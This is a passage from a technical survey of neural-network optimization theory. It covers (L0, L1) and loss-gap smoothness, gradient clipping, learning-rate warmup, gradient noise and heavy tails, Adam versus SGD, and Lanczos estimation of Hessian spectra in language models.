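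Each step at this size lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac12\eta(\theta)\|\nabla f\|^2$. While the gradient norm is above $L_0/L_1$, the decrease is at least a constant times $L_0/L_1^2$, so only a limited number of such steps can occur before the loss runs out of room to fall. That number doesn't depend on the target accuracy $\epsilon$. Once the gradient norm is below $L_0/L_1$ but still above $\epsilon$, the decrease is at least a constant times $\epsilon^2/L_0$, as for an ordinary smooth function with $L = L_0$. Zhang and colleagues prove that clipped gradient descent with exact gradients reaches a gradient norm of $\epsilon$ within

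$$\frac{20L_0\Delta}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{20\max(1, L_1^2)\Delta}{L_0}$$

steps, where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size has to be safe at the steepest point it could meet. Let $M$ be the largest gradient norm among points whose loss is no higher than at the start. The corresponding bound is

$$\frac{4(L_0 + ML_1)\Delta}{\epsilon^2} ,$$

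with $M$ multiplying the term that grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The dependence on $M$ is mostly unavoidable. On a function that grows exponentially, any fixed step larger than about $1/(ML_1)$, up to a logarithmic factor, makes gradient descent diverge. On another function with a long, gentle slope, a step that small makes progress very slow. Crawshaw and colleagues found errors in the original proof of this lower bound and corrected it. In their version, for any fixed step size there is a function that needs at least

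$$\frac{ML_1\left(\Delta - 15\epsilon^2/16L_0\right)}{2\epsilon^2\left(\ln(ML_1/L_0) + 1\right)}$$

steps. With $L_0 = L_1 = 1$, $\Delta = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 1{,}000$, clipping needs at most 20,200 steps on any function in the class, and a fixed step needs at least 63,000 on some function. The difference grows almost in proportion to $M$, so clipping matters most after a poor initialization.

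Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of clipping in two experiments. On $x^4$, starting from $x = 30$ with tuned step sizes, fixed-step gradient descent reached a gradient of 0.36 and the clipped version reached $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The effect was much weaker on a smaller LSTM, where clipping made gradients about 3 times smaller. They had estimated a factor of about 5 from the measured smoothness, and they suspect that gradient noise, which the estimate ignores, explains the difference.

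The case for clipping is weaker when gradients are noisy. Zhang and colleagues assume that the norm of the noise never exceeds a constant, which is stricter than the usual assumption of bounded variance. Under this assumption, clipped and ordinary SGD both have bounds of order $\epsilon^{-4}$. Only the bound for ordinary SGD contains $M$, but both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that clipped SGD is faster.

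Adam may get the same benefit without clipping, since it already divides by a running measure of gradient size. Crawshaw and colleagues trained a 16-layer GPT-2 with Adam on 103 million tokens, with and without clipping at a threshold of 0.25. The threshold was so low that clipping took effect on every batch, yet the final training losses were 2.79 with clipping and 2.76 without. They also prove convergence under their coordinate-wise condition for an algorithm close to Adam. Its denominator uses the square of the averaged gradient, where Adam's uses the square of the current one. The influence of $M$ in their bound shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

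### Where the condition fails

Every polynomial in one variable satisfies the condition, but some polynomials in two variables, such as the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, do not. The gradient of this loss is zero along the valley $ab = 1$, so the condition there reduces to $a^2 + b^2 \le L_0$. No choice of $L_0$ satisfies this along the whole valley, because $a^2 + b^2$ grows without bound.

A Transformer also violates the relaxed assumption, which bounds curvature by a linear function of the gradient norm, at points where the gradient is not zero. Dividing $W_K$ by $c$ and scaling $W_Q$ up by $c$ multiplies the gradient with respect to $W_K$ by $c$ and the matching Hessian block by $c^2$. Curvature therefore grows with the square of the gradient norm and exceeds any linear bound when $c$ is large enough. Shrinking weights that feed directly into a normalization step has the same effect.

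A natural fix is to replace $\|\nabla f\|$ in the condition with a power $\|\nabla f\|^\rho$. This helps only for $\rho < 2$, because Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* that gradient descent with a constant learning rate may diverge when $\rho \ge 2$. No positive power helps on the valley itself, because the gradient there is zero and so is any positive power of its norm.

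An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, removes the infinite valley but does not rescue the condition. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, prove this for a two-layer network with one weight per layer. In the linear case with a target of zero, the loss is

$$\tfrac12a^2b^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2) .$$

At $(a, 0)$ the gradient norm is $\lambda|a|$, and the curvature along $b$ is $a^2 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, moving from $a = 100$ to $a = 1{,}000$ raises the gradient norm from 10 to 100 and the curvature from about 10,000 to about 1,000,000.

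None of this contradicts the measurements, since a single run visits only a small part of parameter space. Any finite run satisfies the condition if $L_0$ is large enough. But if curvature stays high while the gradient becomes small, $L_0$ alone has to bound that curvature, and the condition loses most of its advantage over a single constant $L$.

### Bounding curvature by the loss gap

Alimisis and colleagues replace the gradient norm with the distance from the lowest possible loss $f^*$. A function is $(H_0, H_1)$-smooth if

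$$\|\nabla^2 f(\theta)\| \le H_0 + H_1\,(f(\theta) - f^*) .$$

The function $x^4$ satisfies this condition with $H_0 = H_1 = 6$, since $12x^2 \le 6 + 6x^4$. More generally, every $(L_0, L_1)$-smooth function with a finite lower bound is also $(H_0, H_1)$-smooth, because under $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness the gradient can be steep only well above the minimum. The converse is false, and Liu and colleagues give the counterexample $2x + x\sin x$ for $x \ge 0$. Its slope is zero at infinitely many points, and the curvature at those points grows with $x$, so no bound based on the gradient norm can hold. The loss also grows with $x$, so a bound based on the loss does hold.

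The new condition also holds after averaging, which matters because a training loss is an average over examples. Gradients from different examples can cancel and leave a small total gradient where curvature is high, but loss gaps cannot cancel because they are never negative.

However, the valley $ab = 1$ also violates this condition. The loss there equals $f^*$, so the bound is $H_0$, but the sharpness can be arbitrarily large. Alimisis and colleagues exclude such points either with an L2 penalty or by requiring the layers to be balanced.

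The effect of a penalty is easy to follow on the two-weight loss. With $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ added, the Hessian's norm is at most $a^2 + b^2 + |ab - 1| + \lambda$. The penalty is part of the loss $f$, so $a^2 + b^2 \le 2f/\lambda$, and the squared error gives $|ab - 1| \le \sqrt{2f} \le f + \tfrac12$. Together,

$$\|\nabla^2 f\| \le \lambda + \tfrac12 + \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{\lambda}\right) f .$$

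For small $\lambda$ this gives $H_0 \approx 2.5$ and $H_1 = 1 + 2/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $H_1$ is 21, and at $\lambda = 0.0001$ it is about 20,000, so with a weak penalty the bound holds but is nearly useless. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate operation and adds no penalty to the loss, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it.

In the two-weight example, balance means $a = b$, and the curvature is then at most $3.5 + 3f$ without any penalty. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference $a^2 - b^2$, so a run that starts near balance stays near it. Adam need not preserve this difference.

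In wider networks, equal norms are not enough to bound the curvature. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)x$, with the same training example as before. Choose $a = (t, 0)$ and $b = (1/t, \sqrt{t^2 - 1/t^2})$ for some $t \ge 1$. Both vectors have length $t$ and the network fits the example perfectly, yet the sharpness is $2t^2$. Alimisis and colleagues use a matrix version of this construction to show that $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness fails. In their version the loss stays fixed while the curvature grows, so the construction also rules out bounding the curvature by the loss gap on the same set of points. Their result for all weights of a deep linear network therefore assumes a stronger form of balance, in which $W_i^\top W_i = W_{i+1}W_{i+1}^\top$ for neighboring layers.

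For Transformers, their proof covers a single attention layer with an L2 penalty. Deeper networks need a higher power of the loss gap, $(f - f^*)^\rho$, the form Liu and colleagues study. The linear form still holds if the loss never rises above its starting value, but $H_1$ is multiplied by $\Delta^{\rho-1}$. With $\Delta = 8$ and $\rho = 10$, that factor is about 134 million.

### What the condition proves about warmup

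Learning-rate warmup is the standard practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The loss-gap condition leads to it directly. The step size in the analysis of Alimisis and colleagues is

$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{10H_0 + 20H_1(f(\theta_k) - f^*)} ,$$

which increases as the loss falls. Under $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness the safe step size depends on the gradient norm instead. In some runs the gradient norm rises during the first iterations, so the step size would have to shrink just when practitioners increase it.

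The proof that warmup helps needs more than the smoothness condition. For general non-convex functions, both papers find no improvement beyond constant factors. Alimisis and colleagues get a larger gain under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla f\|^2 \ge 2\mu(f - f^*)$, which means that the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its lowest value. The adaptive step size then brings the loss gap below $\epsilon$ within

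$$\frac{40H_1\Delta}{\mu} + \frac{20H_0}{\mu}\log\frac{H_0}{2H_1\epsilon}$$

steps. Any fixed step size that is safe for the whole class needs, on some function, at least

$$\frac{H_1\Delta}{4\mu(\log\Delta + 1)}\log\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon} .$$

With a fixed step, the starting gap $\Delta$ multiplies the cost of higher accuracy. With warmup, it adds a one-time cost.

The constants in these bounds are too loose to show that warmup beats a fixed step for language models. If $H_0 = H_1$, the lower bound for a fixed step exceeds the upper bound for warmup only when $\Delta$ is above roughly 590, even for very small $\epsilon$. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that starts with uniform guesses has a loss of about 11, far below this threshold. The theorem for SGD also assumes interpolation, meaning that one set of parameters gives every training example its lowest possible loss.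 Text generally violates this assumption because the same words can have different continuations in different examples.

In practice, Alimisis and colleagues divide the scheduled learning rate by $\max(1, f/C)$, where $f$ is the current mini-batch loss and $C$ is a tuned threshold. With $C = 4$ and an initial loss of 11, training starts at 36 percent of the peak learning rate, whereas linear warmup usually starts near zero. They tested this schedule on language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using Adam or AdamW. It matched tuned linear warmup, and both beat training without warmup. But at 410 million parameters, a peak learning rate slightly above the best value caused large loss spikes under the loss-based schedule, and linear warmup was more robust.

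### How well the loss gap fits measured curvature

Alimisis and colleagues tested the condition itself by training the same three sizes of model on web text, using SGD with clipping at 1 and a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$. For much of early training, apart from the very first iterations, the measured smoothness fell roughly linearly with the loss. With Adam at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, this pattern held for fewer iterations, especially in the larger models. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test, training a 6-block character-level model on Shakespeare for 600 steps. Their plot shows a power-law relationship on logarithmic axes, which is weaker evidence for a linear one.

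Alimisis and colleagues give a formula for their readings that uses two gradients from different mini-batches. With these settings no step is longer than 0.0001, so sampling noise could make up a large part of each reading. If that noise shrinks as the loss falls, it would produce a similar downward trend. Liu and colleagues define their estimator with a single loss function at all six points on the segment, so if they kept the data fixed, their result does not have this problem.

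At higher learning rates, the curvature of the 70-million-parameter model fell at first and then began to rise while the loss was still falling, which the condition does not describe. The turning point came at the same loss for every learning rate and both initialization schemes that Alimisis and colleagues tried, which supports some link between curvature and loss. But only about 20 percent of the total reduction in loss came before the turning point. After it, the loss gap shrinks as curvature grows, so $H_0$ has to be large enough to make up the difference and works much like an ordinary smoothness constant for the rest of the run.

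## Gradient norms and gradient noise during training

For non-convex losses, the standard theorem guarantees only that the gradient norm becomes small at some point in the run. In large-scale training, the norm often doesn't become small. The loss can level off while the gradient norm stays the same, and late in a long run the norm can rise while the loss is still falling.

### Loss that settles before the gradient does

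In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tracked the norm of the gradient over the full training set and the noise, meaning the root-mean-square distance between one example's gradient and that full gradient. Their main experiment trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, for 90 passes over the ImageNet dataset, cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 passes. At each learning rate, the loss leveled off, but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same and the noise grew. A 4-layer language model, Transformer-XL, behaved the same way under a cosine learning-rate schedule and at three constant rates. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, the norm could instead reach zero.

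At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the ResNet stopped making clear progress after about 50 passes over the data, and extending training to 300 passes did not reduce its gradient norm.

The theorem allows the gradient norm to stay above zero. With a constant step size $\eta$, the bound on the average squared norm is $2\Delta/(\eta N) + \eta L\sigma^2$, and the second term does not shrink as the run gets longer. For fixed $L$ and $\sigma$ this term should fall with $\eta$, but Zhang and colleagues found larger gradient norms at smaller learning rates, with values of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.6 to 1.2 at 0.01. The noise was also higher at the smaller rate, about 9 compared with about 3.6, and so was the sharpness. If $L$ grows in inverse proportion to $\eta$, then $\eta L$ stays the same and the extra noise raises the second term about sixfold, whereas with fixed $L$ and $\sigma$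 it would drop tenfold. The inequality can still hold, but it is little use for choosing a learning rate when its constants depend on that choice.

The loss can settle without the gradient vanishing because the weights keep moving. On the parabola $\tfrac L2x^2$ with a step size of exactly $2/L$, each step turns $x$ into $-x$, so the loss and the gradient norm stay constant. Zhang and colleagues give a two-variable example, $100\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$, for which $L = 100$. At a step size of 0.04, which is twice $2/L$, gradient descent eventually cycles among a few points. They also prove, without assuming a global $L$, that the time-averaged loss stops changing even if the weights never settle. The theorem does not show how low that loss is.

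### Weight decay and the late rise

Gradient norms can rise near the end of long training runs. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens with AdamW, and the gradient norm more than doubled toward the end. Defazio attributes the rise to the combined effect of weight decay, normalization and the falling learning rate.

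The argument is simplest for plain SGD. Let $w$ be the weights of a layer that feeds directly into a normalization step, and let $\lambda$ be the weight decay. The update is $w' = (1-\eta\lambda)w - \eta g$. The gradient $g$ of such a layer is perpendicular to $w$, as shown earlier, so

$$\|w'\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Ignoring the tiny term in $\eta^2\lambda^2$, the shrinking from weight decay and the lengthening from the gradient step cancel when $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \eta^2\|g\|^2$, which gives

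$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}} .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the predicted ratio is 0.045. Defazio trained a ResNet-50 with these settings and a constant learning rate. Its normalized layers started with different ratios, but quickly converged to the predicted one and stayed there. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the predicted ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

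Both parts of the ratio contribute to that change. The gradient norm of a scale-invariant layer is inversely proportional to the norm of its weights, so if nothing else changes, the weight norm falls by a factor of 1.8 and the gradient norm rises by the same factor. Shrinking these weights doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient norm can rise while the loss falls. It does, however, increase the curvature with respect to these weights by a factor of 3.2.

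Under the same assumptions, $\|w\|^4$ adjusts slowly, approaching its equilibrium with a time constant of $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps. This is 25,000 steps at the settings above and 250,000 after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Near the end of a decaying schedule, the target ratio therefore rises faster than the actual ratio can follow. In Defazio's runs, both ratios rose rapidly at that point but no longer matched closely.

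### The balance under Adam

For AdamW the same derivation works only approximately, and with differently weighted norms. Let $A_i = \sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon$ be the number by which Adam divides the gradient of parameter $i$. If $A$ changes slowly and the optimizer uses no momentum, the equilibrium is

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i^2/A_i}{\sum_i A_i w_i^2} = \frac{2\lambda}{\eta} .$$

Adam's denominator tends to track the size of the gradient. Replacing $A_i$ by $|g_i|$ gives

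$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i|\,w_i^2}{\sum_i |g_i|} = \frac{\eta}{2\lambda} .$$

The left side is a weighted average of the squared weights, and the overall scale of the gradient cancels. AdamW's balance therefore sets the typical size of a weight, about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, and affects the gradient norm only indirectly, because smaller weights have larger gradients. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the weights would eventually become 3.2 times smaller and the gradient 3.2 times larger. The ordinary ratio of gradient norm to weight norm would then rise tenfold, compared with 3.2 times under SGD. The original Adam has no such common balance, because it also divides the weight-decay term by $A_i$. Defazio conjectures that this is a major reason AdamW works better.

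The time constant is now $1/(2\eta\lambda)$. With Defazio's weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is 10,000 steps, and it rises to 100,000 when the learning rate has dropped to a tenth of that value. This probably explains why a run on 10 billion tokens (about 40,000 steps) was too short to show the late rise seen in the run on 200 billion tokens (nearly 800,000 steps).

Not every Transformer layer is scale-invariant, so the better evidence comes from an intervention. Defazio multiplied the weight decay of every linear layer except the output layer by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, which keeps the ratio of weight decay to learning rate, $\lambda/\eta$, constant. This largely removed the increase in the gradient norm during the second half of the run and lowered the loss. In ResNet-50, the same correction removed the sharp final rise but left a slow upward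 trend, so changes in $\lambda/\eta$ explain only part of the increase there.

### Differences between layers, and spikes

When all normalized layers have the same ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, a layer with a gradient ten times larger also has weights ten times larger. It doesn't learn ten times faster, because under SGD the relative change per step, $\eta\|g\|/\|w\|$, is the same in all of these layers. The output layer of a language model has no normalization after it and doesn't follow this rule. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, trained OLMo 2 language models and found that the output layer's weights changed more than those of any other parameter group.

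Training software usually logs the gradient norm of a single batch, which includes noise. For a batch of $B$ independent examples, the expected square of this norm is $\|\nabla f\|^2 + \sigma^2/B$. With a full gradient of norm 0.5, per-example noise $\sigma = 10$ and $B = 256$, values typical of the ResNet runs, the logged norm is about 0.8, and most of its square is noise. The logged norm can rise because of noisier examples, shrinking weights or a steeper loss. If a spike disappears when the gradient is recomputed at the same weights on other data, the batch caused it.

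Adam also limits the damage from such a batch. Suppose a partial derivative usually has magnitude 1 and varying sign, but jumps to 100 for one step. SGD then moves the parameter 100 times as far as usual. Under Adam with its default settings, the outlier moves the parameter by about $3\eta$ in that step and $30\eta$ in total before the momentum fades. The outlier also inflates Adam's denominator, which keeps the parameter's updates below half their normal size for about 1,200 steps. A spike in the gradient norm therefore need not produce a spike in the loss, but it can slow learning long after the norm returns to normal.

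### Bounded variance and heavy tails

The standard theorem assumes that one constant $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient noise everywhere, but this fails even on a parabola. Let an example's loss be $\tfrac12cx^2$, where $c$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average loss is $\tfrac12x^2$ and its gradient is $x$, but each example's gradient is either 0 or $2x$. Each example's gradient therefore differs from the average by $|x|$, so the variance is $x^2$, which is unbounded. This noise is fairly harmless because it vanishes at the minimum.

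In real networks, gradient noise tends to grow during training. Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, found that variance increased during training on common benchmarks and was higher at smaller learning rates, as in the ResNet runs. The variance in a finite run always has a maximum, but an estimate from early steps can be far too low for later ones.

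A weaker assumption allows heavy tails:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g - \nabla f\|^p \le \sigma^p \quad \text{for some } p \text{ between 1 and 2.}$$

The tail index $p$ is 2 when the gradient noise has bounded variance. Lower values allow more extreme errors, including noise with infinite variance. They also make averaging less effective, because the noise of a batch of size $B$ shrinks as $B^{-(p-1)/p}$. Halving the noise requires a batch 4 times as large at $p = 2$ and 8 times as large at $p = 1.5$. In the worst case, the number of gradients needed to reach a gradient norm of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-(3p-2)/(p-1)}$, which is $\epsilon^{-4}$ at $p = 2$ and $\epsilon^{-5}$ at $p = 1.5$.

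Gradient noise on a finite dataset has finite variance, because each example has a finite gradient. The heavy-tailed model, which assumes infinite variance, is still a useful approximation when a few rare examples account for so much of the variance that $\sigma^2$ describes typical batches badly.

### Noise in language models

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-2-style model, on web text. At initialization the noise in the coordinates they sampled had heavier tails than a Gaussian. They also compared the size of the noise with the size of the gradient, both for a single randomly chosen parameter and for an attention matrix. The relationship was close to linear at the start and again at step 4,000. They therefore let the noise in each parameter grow with its partial derivative:

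$$\mathbb{E}|g_i - \nabla_i f|^p \le \sigma_{0,i}^p + \sigma_{1,i}^p|\nabla_i f|^p .$$

Some of the linear relationship between gradient noise and gradient norm could be an artifact. The true gradient is estimated by averaging noisy batches, and any noise left in that average raises both quantities together. The relationship also seems to hold only locally. In the ResNet and Transformer-XL runs, the noise grew while the gradient norm stayed flat or fell, so the constants must have changed during training.

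Yu and colleagues prove convergence for several optimizers under this condition, but only with a large enough batch. For SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its averaged gradient, the batch must be at least $(64\sqrt2\,\sigma_1)^{p/(p-1)}$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the $\sigma_{1,i}$. With $\sigma_1 = 1$, this is 8,192 at $p = 2$ and about 740,000 at $p = 1.5$. Their runs used 512 sequences per batch.

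The evidence for a specific tail index $p$ is less direct. Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, trained a 70-million-parameter model with a family of update rules that depend on a parameter $r$. Setting $r = 2$ gives gradient steps of fixed length, and $r = \infty$ gives Muon, which equalizes the singular values of each matrix's update. According to their theory, raising $r$ should help until about $r = p/(p-1)$, after which performance may level off or get worse. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 40.2 at $r = 2$ to 34.5 at $r = 3$, but only to 33.0 at $r = 8$. They read this as consistent with $p \approx 1.5$, for which $p/(p-1) = 3$.

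That estimate is loose, since placing the turning point at $r = 4$ would give $p \approx 1.33$. Changing $r$ also changes how the steps respond to curvature, so the same pattern could appear with light-tailed noise. Hübler and colleagues measured the noise itself against the gradient over all 1.4 billion training tokens, but they fixed $p$ at 1.5 for that calculation rather than estimating it.

Fazla and colleagues instead asked how the variance depends on the distance from the initial weights $\theta_0$. They fitted the formula $G^2 + C^2\|\theta - \theta_0\|^a$ to OLMo 2 models of three sizes:

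| Parameters | Exponent $a$ | Distance at which the variance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.98 | about 230 |
| 600 million | 1.38 | about 430 |
| 1 billion | 1.49 | about 530 |

The distances in the last column are calculated from the fitted constants, and they are large. A billion weights with a typical size of 0.02 have a total norm of about 630, so the variance of the largest model doubles only after the weights move almost that far. An exponent of $a = 0$ would mean bounded variance, and $a = 2$ gives the earlier model, in which variance grows with the squared distance. For smooth functions, Fazla and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order $\epsilon^{-(4+a)}$ on the number of gradients needed to reach a gradient norm of $\epsilon$. At $a = 1.49$, halving the target norm takes about 45 times as many gradients, compared with 16 times under bounded variance.

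Fazla and colleagues made these measurements on untrained models by moving the weights in random directions, with doubled perturbations for the output layer, rather than following a training run. Random moves don't lower the loss as training does, so the exponents may differ along a real training path. It follows from the formula that the batch should grow as the weights move away from their starting point. In training, this gave a lower validation loss than either a small or a large fixed batch with the same number of tokens, though larger batches late in training could also help for other reasons.

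### Does noise explain Adam's advantage?

*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) proposed that heavy-tailed gradient noise is one cause of SGD's poor performance on attention models. A single extreme gradient can throw SGD far off course, while clipping or Adam's normalization limits its effect but introduces some bias. The proposal is consistent with Adam's larger lead over SGD on language than on images, since language models have heavier-tailed noise. The theory supports clipping better than it supports Adam. Yu and colleagues point out that Adam has no rigorous convergence theory under such noise, and cite a proof that it can converge poorly without clipping.

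Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether removing gradient noise closes the gap between Adam and SGD. On three language tasks and two image tasks, they increased the batch size in roughly fourfold steps up to the entire dataset, and tuned a constant learning rate separately for each batch size and optimizer. On the language tasks, Adam's lead persisted with full batches and in some cases grew. Adam made faster progress per step as the batch grew, while SGD's progress per step hardly changed. Even without momentum, Adam beat SGD with momentum on these tasks at large batch sizes.

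Sign descent keeps only the sign of each partial derivative. When Kunstner and colleagues added momentum to it, it closed most of the gap with Adam in their full-batch runs. Normalizing the length of the whole gradient helped less. Adam's lead in this setting therefore seems to come mostly from treating parameters separately, and less from controlling the overall step length.

At small batch sizes, sign descent could be worse than SGD, which seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' claim that sign-based methods work well with heavy tails. The difference may arise because Kunstner and colleagues took the sign of each batch gradient and then averaged, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged first. Suppose a partial derivative is $-1$ in nine batches out of ten and $+20$ in the tenth, as might happen with a rare word. Its mean is $+1.1$, but the mean of its signs is $-0.8$, so taking signs first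 moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

Sampling noise cannot be the source of the gap in the full-batch runs. However, the models were small, the learning rates had no warmup, and full-batch training allowed so few steps that the runs may have covered only the beginning of a normal run. Kunstner and colleagues also leave open whether heavy tails matter at small batch sizes.

In 2025, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found in *Is Your Batch Size the Problem?* that SGD with momentum can perform similarly to Adam on language models when the batch is small and the settings are well tuned. The same year, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues trained language models stably at batch sizes down to one, even using SGD without momentum (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*).

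This result is hard to reconcile with the heavy-tail explanation. Small batches have the most gradient noise, so if Adam's advantage came mainly from resisting noise, it should be largest there. The result is also hard to explain by the landscape alone, because the loss function is the same at every batch size.

A combination of the two explanations could work. With small batches, noise may force both SGD and Adam to use learning rates far below the limit set by curvature. In the valley $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, that limit is 0.02 for SGD. If noise limited the learning rate to 0.001 times the batch size, SGD could raise its learning rate in proportion to the batch size until it reached 0.02 at a batch size of 20. Beyond that, larger batches would barely help SGD, while an optimizer with a separate step size for each parameter could keep speeding up. This is consistent with the experiments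 of Kunstner and colleagues, where SGD's progress per step stayed nearly constant as the batch size grew. If this explanation is right, Adam's advantage comes from uneven curvature, but noise hides that advantage at small batch sizes.

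## The spread of curvature: Hessian spectra and the condition number

If uneven curvature explains Adam's lead over SGD, it would help to measure that unevenness. The standard measure is the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest to smallest positive eigenvalue, but it is close to meaningless for a Transformer. It ignores the negative eigenvalues, and many other eigenvalues are so close to zero that rounding error can determine their sign.

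### Why the textbook ratio breaks down

Suppose the valley from the earlier example gains a third variable that hardly affects the loss:

$$f(x, y, z) = \tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2 + 10^{-12}z^2).$$

The condition number rises from 100 to $10^{14}$, but $x$ and $y$ converge exactly as before, and starting at $z = 1$ adds only $5 \times 10^{-13}$ to the loss. A large network has many nearly flat directions like $z$. At a minimum of the loss, some have exactly zero curvature, such as the one that scales up $W_Q$ while shrinking $W_K$.

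The largest eigenvalue alone is not enough to predict training speed either. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) compared two image classifiers that differed only in how they computed their normalization statistics. The largest Hessian eigenvalues of the two were almost the same, yet one trained far faster.

A better description needs the whole list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, and the amount of remaining loss that lies along each eigenvector.

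### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

Even when the Hessian is too large to compute, multiplying it by a vector $v$ is cheap, because $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. One exact method computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates again. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead use two ordinary gradients:

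$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla f(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla f(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon} .$$

This is easier to run on models split across many processors, but the result depends on $\varepsilon$. A large $\varepsilon$ mixes in curvature from other points, and a small one magnifies rounding errors. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, distinct large eigenvalues appeared for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

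The Lanczos algorithm turns such products into an estimate of the spectrum. It starts from a random unit vector $q_1$. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by $H$, removes the parts that lie along the previous vectors, and rescales the rest to length one:

$$b_j\, q_{j+1} = Hq_j - a_j q_j - b_{j-1} q_{j-1}, \qquad a_j = q_j^\top H q_j .$$

After $m$ steps, the numbers $a_j$ form the diagonal of a small $m \times m$ matrix, and the $b_j$ fill the positions next to the diagonal. Each eigenvalue of this matrix, called a Ritz value, represents a group of eigenvalues of $H$. The squared first entry of the matching eigenvector is the group's weight, which estimates the fraction of $H$'s eigenvalues in the group.

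In the two-variable valley, two steps recover the spectrum exactly. From $q_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the first product gives $a_1 = 50.5$, $b_1 = 49.5$ and $q_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, and the second gives $a_2 = 50.5$. The small matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 100 and 1, each with weight one half.

In a large model, $m$ is far smaller than the number of eigenvalues, so the probe blurs them together, most severely near zero. For the chosen starting vector, the $m$ Ritz values and weights give the correct average of every polynomial in the eigenvalues up to degree $2m - 1$. Counting the eigenvalues above a small value $\lambda$ requires a polynomial that rises from about 0 at zero to about 1 at $\lambda$. But if a polynomial of degree $k$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ from 0 to the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, its slope there is at most $2k^2/\lambda_1$,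 which Chebyshev polynomials reach at the ends of the interval. The rise therefore takes a distance of at least $\lambda_1/(2k^2)$. Since $k$ is proportional to $m$, the smallest curvature the probe can resolve is of order $\lambda_1/m^2$, or about a hundredth of $\lambda_1$ after ten steps and a millionth after 1,200.

Large negative eigenvalues make this worse, because zero is then in the interior of the range, where polynomials cannot rise as steeply as they can near the edges. If eigenvalues filled the range from $-\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1$, the resolution near zero would be only about $\lambda_1/m$. A few isolated negative eigenvalues have less effect, since each takes only a few steps to resolve.

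Rounding errors also limit the depth. The vectors $q_j$ should all be perpendicular, but in finite precision they gradually stop being so, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) reports several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Storing every $q_j$ and making each new vector perpendicular to all of them fixes this, but it takes a lot of memory.

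### A deep probe of a 150-million-parameter model

The most detailed spectra of a language model come from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They used Adam to train a Transformer with 150 million parameters, or 168 million with the embedding and unembedding matrices, on 3 billion tokens of web text. Separate runs used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. They probed the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix to a depth of 1,200 at 10, 50 and 100 percent of training, with and without Adam's rescaling. The vectors for one checkpoint took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors.

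This depth resolves eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. Each matrix-vector product was averaged over 10 million tokens, and using 100 million made no significant difference. The method also recovered artificial spectra that Meterez and colleagues built from known eigenvalues. Even the matrices without Adam's rescaling include fixed learning-rate multipliers for each type of layer, so they are not quite the plain Hessian.

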